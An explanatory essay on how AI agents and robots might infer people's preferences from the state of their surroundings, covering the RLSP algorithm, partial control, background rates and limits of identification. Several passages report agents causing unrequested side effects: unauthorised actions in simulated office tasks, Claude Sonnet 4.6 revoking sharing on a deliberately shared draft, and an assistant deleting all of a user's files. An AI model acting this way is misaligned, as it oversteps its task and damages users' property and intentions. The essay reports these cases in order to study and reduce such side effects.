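# Inferring a person's preferences from the state of their surroundings when they may not have controlled all of it

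## The assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings as they want

People arrange the places where they live and work to suit themselves. They position furniture, sort files into folders, mend some things and throw others out. A visitor can therefore learn something about what a room's occupant wants by looking around, and in principle an AI system can do the same. AI researchers have studied this as a way to teach household robots and software agents what to leave alone and what to carry on with. The obvious weakness is that nobody controls everything around them. Flatmates, landlords, damp, a small budget and a busy month also affect the state of a room, and an agent that attributes all of it to the occupant's preferences will misjudge what the occupant wants.

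The standard example, described in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), is a household robot whose operator, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door will take the shortest path and smash the vase. Better foresight would not help. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that the robot can predict that the vase will break but has no reason to avoid breaking it.

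But the unbroken vase is evidence of what Alice wants, because she has been using the room for some time. She would have broken the vase if she wanted it broken, and she would probably have knocked it over at some point if she didn't care, since stepping around it takes a little effort. This suggests that she wants it intact. The carpet provides no similar evidence, because it would look the same whether or not she cared about walking on it.

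### What people leave out of their instructions

Alice's lapse is common, because someone who gives an order describes the change they want and rarely thinks of the many things that are already as they should be. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and has an incentive to be quick. To save time, it might track dirt and oil over the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine or slide plates into people's glasses. Its designer could penalize each of these, but only after thinking of it, and the list of things that should stay as they are has no natural end. Shah and colleagues compare this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research that arises because a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

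A *side effect*, such as the broken vase, is a change that an agent causes while doing its task but that the task did not call for. Side effects are a practical problem for the AI agents that now handle email, calendars and shared files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. Among runs in which the agent reached its goal, the figure was 12.8%. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but unambiguous tasks that contained some other trap still led to side effects in 8.4% of runs on average. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

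One remedy, which several researchers have proposed in some form, is to penalise the agent for every change it makes, or for every difference from what would have happened had it done nothing. But such a penalty also discourages changes that people want. If Alice asks for coffee, a robot penalised this way might go out and buy a cup, because making one at home would affect the water and the coffee maker. To prevent only the bad side effects, an agent needs some idea of which changes its user would mind.

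### The optimisation assumption

Shah and colleagues proposed inferring what people want from the room itself. Their premise is that when a robot starts work where people have been acting, the state of the environment "is already optimized for what humans want". This *optimisation assumption* is that people have already acted on their surroundings to bring them closer to what they want.

The assumption is useful because it lets a robot infer preferences that people leave out of their instructions. Alice forgets to mention the vase because it is already intact, as she wants it to be, and the robot can infer that preference from the vase's condition. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah analysed the problem formally and concluded that states are particularly well suited to showing what an agent should not change, which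 is also what people are most likely to forget to specify. The assumption also explains why doing nothing often seems a safe default for a machine. If people have already brought a room close to what they want, most changes will make it worse.

This information also takes little effort to collect. Other methods of learning preferences require the user to spend time demonstrating a task, comparing options or answering questions. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) calls what an agent can learn from the state "effectively free", because the user did the work before the agent arrived.

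The state of a person's surroundings can suggest what a robot should do as well as what it should avoid. A robot that finds a basket of apples beside an apple tree can reasonably conclude that Alice wants apples picked, because someone must have put the apples in the basket. Inferring tasks this way is riskier than inferring prohibitions. A robot that avoids breaking a vase Alice doesn't care about has at worst taken a longer route, but if it picks apples she doesn't want, it may spend hours on a job nobody gave it, perhaps instead of the one she did give it.

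Taken literally, "already optimized" is too strong, since nobody would want a household robot if the household were already perfect. Shah's dissertation describes a "status quo bias" in preferences inferred this way. Because the agent assumes the room is as its owner wants it, it tends to conclude that the room should stay exactly as it is, even if there are dirty dishes. The agent then needs another source of information about what to change, usually the user's instructions. The weaker assumption, that people have brought their surroundings as close to what they want as they could, is easier to believe, but the main difficulty is working out how much they could change.

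### The basic terms

The *state* is how the environment is when the agent first observes it, for example the position and condition of the objects in a room, or the contents and settings of the files on a disk. A *feature* is one describable aspect of a state, such as the number of broken vases. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the environment changes, by itself and in response to actions. For example, dust settles on its own, and a vase breaks when someone walks into it and stays broken.

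A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving each state a numerical score. Shah and colleagues use a simple kind, which multiplies each feature of the state by a weight and adds up the results. If Alice's weight on broken vases is minus ten and her weight on everything else is zero, a room with two broken vases scores minus twenty, no matter how dusty it is. Learning her preferences means estimating these weights.

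In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), an agent watches someone behave, usually in a set of demonstrations, and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Learning from a state is a harder version of IRL because the agent sees only the final state and must also work out what behaviour led to it.

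People also make mistakes, so the agent cannot assume that everything they did was for the best. Most work on this subject models people as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of their choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes a parameter for how reliably a person picks the better option. When the parameter is 1, a person chooses an option worth one point more than its rival about 2.7 times as often, and an option worth three points more about 20 times as often. When it is 0, the person chooses at random. Under this model, if Alice did not care about the vase in the room she crosses every day, she might still step round it on a given morning by chance, so one safe crossing is only weak evidence that she cares, while a year of them is much stronger evidence.

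Jeon and colleagues extend the same model from actions to states. A robot that finds shoes in a neat row by the front door can treat the row as a choice that someone made from among all the ways the shoes might have ended up. The options that a person could in fact have chosen from are the *choice set*. The robot knows the choice set when it shows Alice two things and she picks one, but it has to guess when it only finds the shoes in a row. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants.

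### What the user did not control

The central difficulty, as Lindner and colleagues put it, is that the agent must distinguish the aspects of the state that the user "couldn't control" from those they "deliberately designed". *Control* here means that the user could have changed a feature through some action open to them.

An agent may carefully preserve a mess that the person made by accident, or undo something the person did on purpose. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests in simulated workplaces, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the task of locking down sensitive files, and in doing so it revoked public access to a draft blog post that the owner had shared on purpose. A file's sharing setting looks the same whether the owner chose to leave it open or forgot to close it.

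Control can be missing, or partly missing, for four reasons.

Suppose the radio in a shared kitchen always plays a sports station. One flatmate may have chosen it while the others put up with it to keep the peace, in which case an agent that works for one of the others would be wrong to tune every radio in the flat to match. Lindner and colleagues note that in any realistic setting many people shape the state together, each constrained by the others, but their own method assumes a single person. These constraints affect even the things a user did arrange. Her shelf in the fridge may be exactly as she wants it, given that the others left her only one.

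Some features of a person's surroundings come about by chance or nature. Dust settles on Alice's vase without any effort from her and would do so under almost any preferences she might have, so a dusty vase is little evidence that she likes dust or even that she is indifferent to it. An agent inferring her preferences should therefore consider the *background rate*, the probability that a feature would be as it is if the person had no influence on it. This rate is close to one for dust on a vase and close to zero for shoes in a neat row. An agent can estimate such rates only if it knows how the environment changes. If it did not know that dust settles by itself, it would have to explain the dust by Alice's wishes. Even an intact vase may be weak evidence that Alice values it, because a vase on a high shelf in a room she seldom enters would probably have survived whatever she thought of it.

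Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Strictly speaking, Bob does have control, since he could tidy up tonight, but he would have to give up sleep or work that matters more to him. The mess is therefore evidence that he values a tidy room less than the hours it would take to clean it. It is poor evidence of how tidy he would like the room to be if tidying took him no time or effort, which is what an agent offering to clean it needs to know.

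People can choose only from the options that are available and that they notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more peanuts but has a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a mistake about which options a person was choosing from leads the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. A robot could make the same kind of mistake about a brand in a kitchen cupboard if the local shop stocks no other.

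These reasons often occur together. A tenant may have beige walls because the landlord chose the color, repainting is too expensive, and the tenant barely notices them anymore. Those walls look the same as walls that someone carefully chose to paint beige.

### What an agent might do about it

In one approach from the literature, an agent could assume by default that Bob wants his room as it is and leave the laundry on the floor until somebody objects. In another, it could interpret the room only through a model of what Bob was able to do. *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, by Shah and colleagues, takes this second approach. Its algorithm, RLSP, considers the past actions that could have produced the state and gives weight to features that took effort. An agent of this kind that also knew Bob's working hours could discount the mess.

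A third option is for the agent to be cautious about changing Bob's surroundings without concluding that he likes them as they are. It might stack the papers on his desk but throw none of them away. Similarly, OpenAI tells its models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. If a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, for instance, the model could archive them instead and check that the user agrees.

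The agent could instead ask Bob what he wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov think asking would be ideal whenever the inferred preferences conflict with the instructions, although in their own experiments the robot adds the two together. Bob could answer in a few words, but in this example he has no time to spare, and a robot that asked him about every sock would soon be a bigger burden than the mess.

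## How much a state shows when control is uncertain

An intact vase is evidence that Alice wants it intact only if it was more likely to survive if she cared than if she didn't. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the vase was ten times more likely to survive if Alice cared, a robot that began with even odds should now put the odds that she cares at ten to one. A robot that has just arrived has difficulty estimating this ratio because both probabilities depend on events it did not see.

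### Adding up the possible pasts

RLSP, the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, deals with the missing events by considering all the ways they could have gone. The robot assumes that Alice acted in the room for a certain number of steps before it arrived. A *trajectory* is one complete history of those steps, from how the room started to what Alice did and what happened each time. For any reward function Alice might have, the robot can work out how probable a trajectory is by multiplying together the probability of the starting state, the probability that she would choose each action, and the probability that each action would have the result it had. The probability of the state is then a sum:

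p(state | reward) = the sum of p(trajectory | reward) over every trajectory that ends in that state

The action probabilities come from the Boltzmann-rational model, and the value of an action includes what it is likely to lead to later.

To illustrate the sum, suppose Alice crosses the room once a day for five days. Each time, she either steps round the vase, which takes one point of effort, or walks straight on and breaks it. We treat each crossing as a separate choice to keep the arithmetic simple. If she doesn't care about the vase, she steps round it with probability 0.27. If breaking it is as bad for her as three points of effort, she steps round it with probability 0.88. The vase stays intact only if she steps round it all five times. The probability of that trajectory is about 0.0014 if she doesn't care and 0.53 if she does, so the likelihood ratio is about 377, compared with 3.3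 for a single crossing.

The carpet looks the same after every trajectory, so the probabilities add up to one whatever Alice thinks of carpets, and the likelihood ratio is therefore one.

RLSP does not try every reward function in turn. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that makes the observed state more probable, which mathematicians call the *gradient*. Had the robot watched Alice, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would give it the gradient for the trajectory it saw. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient for a single state is an average of these IRL gradients, one for each trajectory that could have led there:

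gradient for the state = the average IRL gradient, with each trajectory weighted by p(trajectory | state, current guess)

If chance plays no part, the IRL gradient is the feature counts along the trajectory minus the counts the robot would expect if Alice had started from the same place and acted on its current guess at her reward function. Suppose the current guess is that she wants the vase broken. As Lindner and colleagues explain, every history that fits the real room contains an unbroken vase, while the simulated Alice breaks it. The difference lowers the weight on broken vases. In this example, the weight would keep falling without limit under the likelihood alone, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes an intact vase more likely. A prior that favours weights near zero, like the one Shah and colleagues use, keeps the weight finite.

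The sum depends on two further assumptions about time. The first is about the starting state. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing Alice walk out of San Francisco airport. Which flight she likely took depends on whether she set off from New York or Tokyo. Similarly, walls that were already beige when a tenant moved in show only that the tenant hasn't repainted them. The second assumption is that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. If the robot starts work the evening before she goes on holiday, it will find a packed suitcase in the hall. Its model doesn't include the next morning, when she picks the suitcase up, so the robot may conclude that she likes having it there.

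### Luck, and things beyond the user's reach

Subtracting expected features from observed ones gives wrong results when chance is involved. Suppose Alice has an unlabelled tulip bulb that is equally likely to flower red or white. She can plant it or leave it in the bag, and the robot later finds a red tulip in the garden. Planting the bulb suggests that she wanted a flower, but the colour is no evidence of her preferences because she couldn't choose it.

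If the robot starts with all its weights at zero, its simulated Alice plants the bulb half the time, so the robot expects an average of 0.25 red tulips and 0.25 white ones. It observes one red tulip and no white ones. Subtracting the expected numbers from the observed ones raises the weight on red by 0.75 and lowers the weight on white by 0.25, as though Alice had picked red over white.

Shah and colleagues' gradient contains a correction for this. At each step it adds the features Alice could expect once she had acted but before chance had decided the result, and subtracts those she could expect afterwards. Having planted the bulb, she could expect half a red tulip and half a white one, and she got one red. The correction is therefore minus 0.5 for red and plus 0.5 for white:

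| | Observed | Expected at the start | Correction for chance | Total change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tulips | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| White tulips | 0 | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The robot now concludes that Alice likes tulips and has no view on which colour she prefers.

IRL can usually do without this correction because lucky and unlucky results balance out over many demonstrations. A robot that sees one garden has only one result to learn from. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless left the correction out of their larger version of the algorithm, because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero. That is reasonable for their simulated running robots, since the correction is exactly zero wherever each action has only one possible result. In Alice's garden, leaving it out would bring back the mistake about red.

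Features that Alice cannot affect at all drop out of the inference. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) divides a state into controllable variables and uncontrollable ones, meaning those whose course the actor's actions cannot change. Take the weather as the uncontrollable part. If the weather also leaves the effects of Alice's actions unchanged, and contributes its own separate amount to her score, then liking rain gives her no reason to do one thing rather than another. The probability of the state splits in two:

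p(room and weather | reward) = p(room | reward) × p(weather)

The weather is equally likely under every reward function, so its probability cancels out of any likelihood ratio and adds nothing to the gradient. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, for example, the algorithm gave no weight to the position of a toy train that ran around its track by itself.

The split fails if Alice's actions depend on the weather. For example, we can learn more about her from seeing an umbrella by the door on a wet day than from considering the umbrella and the rain separately.

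A feature that drops out of the inference may still matter a great deal to Alice. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026), a study of how learning systems decide what information to keep, separates whether an agent can change a feature from whether the feature affects its reward. Methods that keep only what the agent can change will discard any other feature, even one that affects its reward. A robot inferring Alice's preferences from her flat has a similar problem. She may hate the lorries that unload under her window at six in the morning, but unless she has bought earplugs, her flat would look the same if she didn't mind them. RLSP would leave the weight on lorries at zero. A robot that also books deliveries for the building would then treat her as indifferent, even though it has no information about whether she minds the lorries.

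Part of the trouble is that RLSP produces a single best estimate, in which a zero weight can mean either that Alice is indifferent or that the robot doesn't know what she prefers. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the range of plausible reward functions. A robot using it could identify which weights were still very uncertain and ask Alice about those. In early trials this version was slower and noisier, so they did not test it further.

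Jeon and colleagues treat a state as a choice from all the states there might have been. They note that their formula is close to RLSP's but not the same, since it puts the rewards of the possible histories directly into the exponent and compares the result across states. It does not include the probability that an action would have a given result. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely and Alice values sun at one point more than rain. If the choice set contains both a sunny and a rainy version of her room, the formula gives sun a probability of 0.73, as if she had chosen the weather, whereas RLSP would give 0.5. A robot using the choice formula therefore has to leave states with different weather out of the choice set, which means deciding beforehand what Alice could control.

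### When the agent does not know who was in control

Robots will often be unsure what a person could control. Suppose a robot finds the blind in Alice's office down. She may have a switch for it, or a timer may run all the blinds in the building. Let c be the probability that she controls the blind. Let b be the background rate, here the probability that the timer would have it down at this hour. If Alice does control it, the blind is down with probability q1 when she wants it down and q0 when she doesn't. Since it can be down because of her or because of the timer, the likelihood ratio is

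(c × q1 + (1 − c) × b) / (c × q0 + (1 − c) × b)

The table uses q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 to allow for Alice sometimes forgetting about the blind. In the last column, the robot starts with even odds.

| Probability that Alice controls the blind (c) | Probability that the timer would have it down (b) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she wants it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 70% |
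| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 6.33 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 71% |
| 0 | any | 1 | 50% |

Doubt about whether the person controlled the blind weakens the evidence quickly when the timer has a 50% chance of having the blind down, but much less when the timer rarely lowers it. The evidence is slightly stronger with a 10% chance that the person had control and a timer that rarely lowers the blind than with a 50% chance of control and a timer that often does.

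The ratio is a weighted average of 9, its value if Alice was in control, and 1, its value if she was not. The weight on 9 is the probability that she was in control given that the blind is down and she didn't want it down. With c at 0.5, that weight is one in six when b is 0.5 and two in three when b is 0.05. Psychologists have modelled human learning similarly. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, people chose between mines while hidden agents sometimes determined what they got. In one of the study's models, a person learns less about a mine from a result when a hidden agent is more likely to have caused it.

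These weights also show why a state that would rarely arise by itself is evidence of control. Before anyone sees the blind, there is a 50% chance that Alice controls it and a 50% chance that she wants it down. Finding it down raises the probability that she controls it to 91% if the timer would have had a 5% chance of lowering it, but reduces that probability to 34% if the timer would have had a 95% chance. *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* describes people judging their own control in a similar way, by comparing how likely a result would be if they were in control with how likely it would be if someone else was.

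Lindner and colleagues give the example of an elaborate house of cards in the middle of a room. Even people who have never seen one know they shouldn't knock it over, since it "certainly didn't build itself". It is so improbable that b is close to zero, and the likelihood ratio is close to 9 even if the robot began with serious doubts about control.

But a house of cards shows only that somebody built it, not that Alice did, so the background rate b includes what other people do. Suppose there are shoes in a neat row by the door, and an even chance that Alice had any say in how they were arranged. If she lives alone, b might be 0.01, and the row gives a ratio of 8.3 in favour of her wanting them tidy. If she shares the flat with someone who lines up shoes on most days, b might be 0.6, and the same row gives a ratio of only 2.1.

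The model also applies to what the robot doesn't find. Suppose the timer nearly always has the blind down at this hour, with b at 0.95 and c at 0.5. A lowered blind then gives a ratio of only 1.76 in favour of her wanting it down, but a raised one gives 6.33 in favour of her wanting it up. An agent that only looks for conspicuous arrangements will miss evidence that somebody has prevented the usual outcome.

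Setting q0 at 0.1 assumes that someone who doesn't want the blind down will usually raise it. Someone who doesn't care about blinds might leave it down half the time. In that case, the evidence that Alice wants it down rather than not caring is only 1.8 to 1, even if she certainly controls it. If the robot saw four lowered blinds and treated them as independent, it would multiply four ratios of 2.33 and get a combined ratio of about 30. But if one switch or timer moves all four, they are a single observation and the ratio is still 2.33.

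### Control that depends on what the person wants

So far the model has assumed that c is the same whether or not Alice wants the blind down. This is often false, because people make an effort to gain control of things they care about. For example, someone who can't work in glare might ask the building manager for a switch.

Suppose Alice has control with probability 0.8 if she wants the blind down and 0.2 if she doesn't. When b is 0.05, the likelihood ratio rises from 6.33 to 12.2. This is higher than the ratio of 9 under certain control because, if Alice doesn't want the blind down, the timer usually controls it and rarely lowers it. When b is 0.5, the ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.95. The timer still usually controls the blind if Alice doesn't want it down, but now lowers it half the time.

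The dependence can also run the other way. A person with a bad back has the most reason to want heavy pans on a low shelf and is the least able to move them there. If the probability of control is 0.2 for someone who wants the pans low and 0.8 for someone who doesn't, with a background rate of 0.05, then pans on a high shelf are almost no evidence against wanting them low, at 1.17 to 1. A robot that assumed the same even chance of control for everybody would put it at 1.76 to 1, and its error would be greatest for the people who most need the help.

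An agent can handle this by estimating c separately for people who want the feature and people who don't, but it cannot get those estimates from the room.

### Bob's messy room

The time and effort needed to change things should be treated separately from control, since a person can have full control and still leave things in a state they don't want. Bob, for example, is too busy to clean his room, but setting c to 1 and applying the formula would give a ratio of 9 in favour of his wanting the mess.

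Suppose a tidy room is worth 15 points to Bob, but tidying it would take time worth 40 points to him, so he rightly leaves it messy. A robot that knows what that time is worth can conclude only that a tidy room is worth less than 40 points to Bob. If the robot could tidy the room at a loss of 1 point, it would need to know whether a tidy room is worth more than 1 point to him, and the mess gives little evidence of that.

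Suppose the robot initially thinks that a tidy room is worth between minus 20 and 100 points to Bob, with all values equally likely. A negative value means that he would rather have his things where they are. The robot's average estimate is 40. When it sees the mess, it rules out everything above 40, and the average drops to 10. The mess is therefore evidence against tidying, but tidying for 1 point still looks worthwhile, with an expected gain of 9 points (the true gain would be 14). A robot that ignored Bob's time would rule out everything above zero, and its average estimate would be minus 10. It would conclude that Bob likes the mess, and it might protect the mess from other people.

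One-third of the remaining range is negative, so the mess still leaves a fair chance that Bob would be annoyed to find his papers in a drawer.

The result hardly changes if Bob is imperfectly rational. Suppose the reliability parameter is 0.1, so that a difference of ten points makes one option about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A Bob who values tidiness at 15 then leaves the room messy with probability 0.92, and a Bob who doesn't care about tidiness does so with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the mess is almost no evidence of whether Bob values tidiness. If the robot left out the 40 points of time, it would calculate a ratio of 2.7. So q1 and q0 are close together when tidying takes a lot of time, whereas both are irrelevant when Bob has no control over the room.

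Effort also makes action more informative than inaction. If Bob had tidied his room in the same busy week, a robot that assumed he was rational could conclude that a tidy room was worth more than 40 to him. Shah and Krasheninnikov say more generally that something that takes effort will not happen under most reward functions, so when it happens, only a few reward functions can explain it.

RLSP can infer Bob's preferences correctly only if its model includes his job. If the model includes only the room, the simulated Bob has nothing else to do all week, so the only possible explanation for the mess is that he doesn't mind it.

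### The dusty vase and learning what happens by itself

A wrong background rate can make neglect look like a preference. Suppose Alice's dusty vase is on a high shelf, with an even chance that she can reach it. If the background rate b is about 0.95, the dust gives a ratio of 1.76 in favour of her wanting the vase dusty. A robot that doesn't account for dust settling by itself might set b at 0.05 and get 6.33. It will conclude that Alice made an effort to keep the vase dusty, and may refuse to wipe it. It would also underestimate how strongly a clean vase suggests that she dusts it, finding a ratio of 1.76 instead of 6.33.

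Theory suggests that the problem is general. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all the models of behaviour used to infer rewards are sensitive to errors in the transition function, which gives the probability of each result of each action. The standard of success is strict, since the inferred reward has to lead to exactly the same behaviour as the true one. With a nearly correct transition function, the behaviour should presumably be nearly correct too. It probably does little harm if a robot thinks that a vase gets dusty in four weeks when it takes three, but leaving dust out altogether does cause trouble.

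Shah replies to this worry that dynamics are an empirical matter and don't depend on anybody's values. A capable AI system should learn facts such as how fast dust settles whether or not it is trying to infer preferences, so the hard part of the inference would get easier as systems improved. The reply has held up well for general facts, and any current language model can explain that dust settles on vases. But it leaves open how a robot would learn what Alice in particular could control, or what her building's timer does at six o'clock. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cannot learn dynamics from a single state.

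An agent can learn local facts by experimenting. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) describes a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. The lamp also occasionally comes on or changes colour by itself. By comparing what happens when it flips a switch with what happens when it does nothing, an agent can work out which property each switch controls and how often the lamp changes by itself. But this only shows what the agent can control, which may differ from what the person can control. For example, a robot may be able to change the heating through an app for which Alice has never had the password.

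Another way to identify what people control is to compare them. From video with no record of anyone's actions, a learner cannot in general tell what a person controls from what merely changes over time. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) addresses this by comparing videos of different agents in the same environment. Features that the agents control will behave differently from one agent to the next, while the rest will behave the same for all of them. In the simplest version, a program learns to guess which agent a frame came from. If one tenant has the lamp on during 80% of evenings and another during 30%, while it rains equally often for both, the program will guess best by using the lamp and ignoring the rain.

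Levine and colleagues prove that their method works when the agents behave differently enough in every situation and when none of them responds to things outside their control. They demonstrate it on a toy problem. The second condition will often fail in a home, because people shut their windows when it rains. The first is a more serious problem for inferring preferences, because nearly everybody keeps vases intact. Intact vases therefore look the same in every flat, and the method would class them, like the weather, as something the residents don't control.

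The reply about dynamics is weakest when the dynamics include people. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) considers robots whose behaviour affects a person, and says the assumption of known dynamics is hard to satisfy when humans are part of the system. Its method learns how the robot's behaviour changes the outcome for the person and, at the same time, which outcomes the person prefers. It chooses questions for the user that help with both. The dynamics don't have to be known beforehand, but the user has to answer the questions.

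A robot with a perfect model of the world could still misread someone whose model was wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested this in simple grid environments where a move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The simulated people underestimated that risk, but the learner assumed they knew the true risk. The errors in the inferred reward grew with the misunderstanding, at different rates in different environments, and depended mainly on how much the false belief changed what the people did. For example, some people put a teaspoon in the neck of an open bottle of champagne because they believe it keeps the fizz in. If Alice does this, a robot that knows the spoon does nothing, and assumes she knows this too, will conclude that she likes having a spoon there.

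## What past states cannot identify

A robot with weak evidence can wait for more. One safe crossing is weak evidence that Alice values her vase, but a year of them is nearly conclusive. Some questions can't be answered by watching longer, because two different accounts of what she wants predict exactly the same observations. Economists call this a failure of *identification*. Preferences are identified if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine them.

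To work out how probable an observation is, the robot needs an account of Alice that covers her preferences, what she could do, what she believed and how well she chooses. If two accounts give each possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always one, and no number of observations will change the robot's odds between them.

### A flat without a cat

Suppose Alice asks a software agent to find her a new flat. The agent has a photograph of her present flat for every day of the past ten years, and none of them shows a cat. Perhaps she doesn't want one, or perhaps she would love one but her lease, which the agent has never seen, forbids it. The photographs would show no cat in either case, so the agent can't use them to tell which is true, but the right search depends on the answer. If she wants a cat, the agent should drop every flat that bans pets. If she doesn't, dropping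 them would needlessly exclude much of the market.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from behavioural science in which people do something only if they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. A cat in Alice's flat would suggest that she had all three, but the absence of a cat shows only that she lacked at least one of them, which may not have been the motivation.

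Looking at more people helps only partly. Suppose the building has 100 flats and 20 of them have cats. Everyone who wants a cat and may have one gets one, and nobody breaks a lease. Then at least 20 tenants want cats, but all 100 might if the other 80 leases forbid cats. If the agent knows that at least half the leases allow cats, the maximum is 70, made up of the 20 owners and 50 tenants whose leases forbid cats. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data and the assumptions narrow the answer to a range.

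The agent could narrow the range to between 20 and 40 by also assuming that cats are equally popular with tenants whose leases allow them and tenants whose leases don't. But cat lovers look for leases that allow cats, so the assumption is probably false.

### Two worlds with the same record

In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) state the problem as a short theorem about language models that advise a person from an archive of diaries, messages and earlier summaries. Suppose two possible worlds give the same probability to every archive the model might see, but a different action is best in each. Then any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

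The archive has the same distribution in both worlds, so the procedure's recommendation does too. If it recommends the first action with probability 0.7, it recommends the second with probability at most 0.3, so it errs at least 70% of the time in the world where the second is best. In general, the two probabilities add up to at most one, so the smaller is at most a half. The procedure therefore errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the archive is.

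This limit applies to the worst case. An agent that knew from other sources that most tenants don't want cats could do much better than half on average, but its success would come entirely from that knowledge, not from Alice's photographs.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the two records match exactly, which is hard to believe for a whole life. Somebody who wanted a cat for ten years would probably have fed a neighbour's cat or complained about the lease in an email. The argument still gives a limit when the records are merely similar. If no kind of archive is more than 10 percentage points likelier in one world than in the other, the error rate is at least 45% in one of the two worlds. But small differences add up over the years, so in that case a longer record does help. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that sees only the photographs than for one that reads Alice's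 email.

Alpay and Alpay write that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds could break the tie, but copies of what is already in the archive can't. They also describe an ideal procedure that recommends an action only if it is the single best one under every account that hasn't been ruled out, and otherwise returns "unresolved". They distinguish this from recommending that the person wait, since waiting is itself an action and may be the wrong one.

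### When the person may not be rational

Even if the agent could see every lease and lock and knew what Alice controlled, it would still have to assume something about how well she turns her wishes into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that observation alone cannot supply this assumption.

The observer in this problem knows how the environment works and exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is called the person's *policy*. The observer has to split that policy into a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever mixture of reasoning, habit and bias turns the reward function into the policy. A robot that finds only the state of a room knows far less than this observer, so it can't work out anything the observer can't.

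The first result is that every reward function fits every policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces what the person actually does. For example, Alice steps round her vase every morning, but she could want it broken and have a planner that makes her step round things regardless.

An agent with no assumptions about the planner therefore can't protect itself against serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. This is because whatever the agent gains under any reward function it loses under the exact opposite one, so its two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy. At least one of them must be half the gap or more, and the agent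 can't tell which reward function is the true one.

The natural reply is that the vase story is absurdly contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. The main contribution of the paper is to show that this doesn't work. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives exactly that. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three silly explanations are hardly more complicated than the policy:

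- Alice wants nothing at all, and simply does what she does.
- She gets a point at each moment for doing whatever she is about to do, and is perfectly rational.
- She loses a point at each moment for doing what she does, and always picks the worst option.

A believable explanation takes a longer program because it has to record Alice's actual biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The program would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue at length that believable explanations are longer, but leave this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a believable explanation. They also admit that the believable explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived programming language.

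Even if preferring simpler explanations could rule out the silly ones, it would not determine the direction of Alice's preferences. If we reverse every preference in the best account of her and also make her planner pursue the opposite of what she wants, the policy is unchanged and the program is only a few symbols longer.

An agent acting for Alice needs to know which reward function to serve, and the two it can't tell apart call for opposite actions. In physics a tie like this would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally good for making predictions.

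Choosing between explanations that fit the observations equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about which wishes are likely or what counts as roughly rational that no observation could establish. RLSP relies on the strong assumption that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which excludes the possibility that she usually picks what she likes least. People must rely on such assumptions too, because they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

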